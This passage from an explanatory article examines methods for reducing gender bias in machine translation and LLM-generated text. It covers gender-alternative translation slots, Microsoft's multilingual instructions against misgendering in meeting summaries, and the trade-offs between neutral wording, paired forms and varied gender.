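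It offered alternatives for between 77 per cent (Russian) and 94 per cent (Portuguese) of the sentences that needed them. The difference in BLEU between the masculine and feminine versions shrank from 5.3–12.5 points to 0.8–3.2 points, depending on the language. General translation quality stayed the same in German and Spanish and dropped slightly, by 0.3 to 0.7 BLEU points, in the other four languages.

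The slots matched the human translators' slots much less often, with a precision of 38 to 62 per cent, though some of the mismatches may be different but correct wordings. The main reason to want the system is that it would save editing time. That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not test the system on users. In a long document, a user might have to make dozens of choices, or make one and trust the software to apply it throughout.

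What the software does when users don't choose is just as important. The researchers needed a single translation to measure general quality, so they had the system pick the more probable form in each slot. If software did the same for users, everyone who didn't open the menu would get the default again.

The method covers only masculine and feminine forms, but English also allows a neutral one. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite a translation in neutral English, then applies simple rules to turn that into all-female and all-male versions. This works because English has *they*. A Spanish version of the software would need neutral wording, which is hard for models to produce.

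### Forty-two languages in one application

*A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* describes how Microsoft researchers wrote separate instructions for 42 languages and dialects to reduce misgendering in one product feature, automatic meeting summaries. They began with the company's style guides for inclusive writing and asked ten native speakers of each language to rate their agreement with them from 1 to 5. A Croatian speaker compared the task to "trying to install a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson", but the average rating was 4.2. Hebrew scored 3.4 and German 3.7.

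The Germans disagreed mainly about the gender star, which the council that regulates German spelling has not accepted. The researchers therefore changed the instruction. The model should now look for a neutral noun first, and use a form like *Benutzer\*innen* ("users") in place of *ein Benutzer* only if there is none and the user has already written with stars. This sensibly avoids imposing a disputed spelling, but someone who always writes in the masculine will never see the star.

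To test the instructions, the researchers had GPT-4o write transcripts of 20 fictional meetings in each of 27 languages, and native speakers corrected the transcripts. GPT-4o then summarised each meeting with and without the instructions, and three native speakers judged the summaries.

| Judged by people, average of 27 languages | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that assume a gender nobody stated | 70% | 24% |
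| Summaries that get a stated gender wrong | 26% | 14% |
| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The quality score covers fluency, grammar and completeness, so this result is the best evidence from any of these methods that avoiding unsupported genders doesn't have to make a text worse. The researchers don't report length.

The first row probably exaggerates the benefit. Both versions of the prompt required the model to "name and specify the gender of all participants first", although some participants had no stated gender, so the model had to guess to comply. The instructions being tested in effect cancelled this requirement, and summaries written without it would presumably contain fewer guesses to begin with. The row also counts guesses of either gender, so it doesn't show how many were masculine.

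Errors about a stated gender fell in only 54 per cent of the languages. They rose slightly in Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian, and a great deal in Russian. With 20 meetings per language, each summary counts for five percentage points, so the small increases may be chance, but the Russian one is less likely to be. GPT-4o also judged the summaries, and its ratings showed an improvement in Russian, so a company that relied on automatic checks would have missed the increase.

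### Neutral wording, both genders or a mixture

These methods have different aims. Some, such as *GeNRe*, try to leave gender out, while the Polish project mostly names women and men together. A developer could also vary gender across outputs, so that a model writes about a female engineer in one story and a male engineer in the next.

| Aim | Result | Masculine count | Women named? |
|---|---|---|---|
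| Neutral wording | *le lectorat* | Falls | No |
| Both genders | *les lectrices et les lecteurs* | Falls only if the pair counts as inclusive | Yes |
| Varied gender | *les lectrices* in some texts, *les lecteurs* in others | Falls | In some texts |

Varying gender is a poor choice for groups, because *les lectrices* ("the female readers") leaves out the men. It makes more sense for single characters in fiction. Pairs such as *les lectrices et les lecteurs* always name women but take more space and leave out non-binary people. Neutral wording can cover everyone, and it annoys fewer readers than visible pairs or gender stars. *GeNRe* uses neutral wording partly for that reason.

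But a lower masculine count doesn't mean that women have become more visible. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about engineers, with 60 men, 10 women and 30 characters of no stated gender. If an instruction to avoid gender halves the numbers of both men and women, the masculine count falls from 60 to 30, but the number of women also falls, from 10 to 5, and men still outnumber women six to one. The animal stories also had many characters without a gender and very few females.

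Readers of neutral wording may supply a gender themselves, and in the German naming experiment such wording did less to bring women to mind than forms that mention them. *GeNRe* acknowledges that neutral wording seems less effective against male bias, although nobody had tested collective nouns in particular. Collective nouns may also bring men to mind, since *lectorat*, for example, is grammatically masculine, and Storme's experiments found that French readers lean towards men even for masculine nouns that apply equally to women.

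Neutral wording can also erase a gender that someone has stated. The Microsoft researchers count this as misgendering in their introduction, for example when a system writes neutrally about a person whose pronouns it has been given. But their two measures cover only wrong or unsupported genders, so a summary that referred to every woman in the meeting as "a participant" could still score well.

In translation, varying the gender would spread errors between women and men without reducing the total. If a system translates 100 short biographies with no cue to gender, 50 about women and 50 about men, always using the masculine gets all 50 women wrong. Choosing at random gets about 25 women and 25 men wrong, so people still have to correct about 50 texts. That is fairer, which some would think reason enough to do it, but only asking the user or using neutral wording reduces the total. A random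 choice could also give one person two genders in the same document.

Fiction has no correct answer for a character's gender, so the difficulty is choosing what mix of genders to aim for. Half the engineers could be women, or the share could match the workforce, and these targets produce very different stories. Developers also have to check individual occupations, because a model can reach an even split overall by making every nurse a woman and every plumber a man.

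A developer who trains a model only to lower its masculine count will probably get neutral wording, because models already use it more often than they name both genders. In the answers that Doyen and Todirascu collected to French prompts without masculine generics, neutral nouns made up 15 to 18 per cent of the nouns for people, depending on the model, and inclusive forms made up less than 1 per cent. Their separate ratios for neutral and inclusive forms would show a shift towards neutral wording, but the German neutrality score would not.
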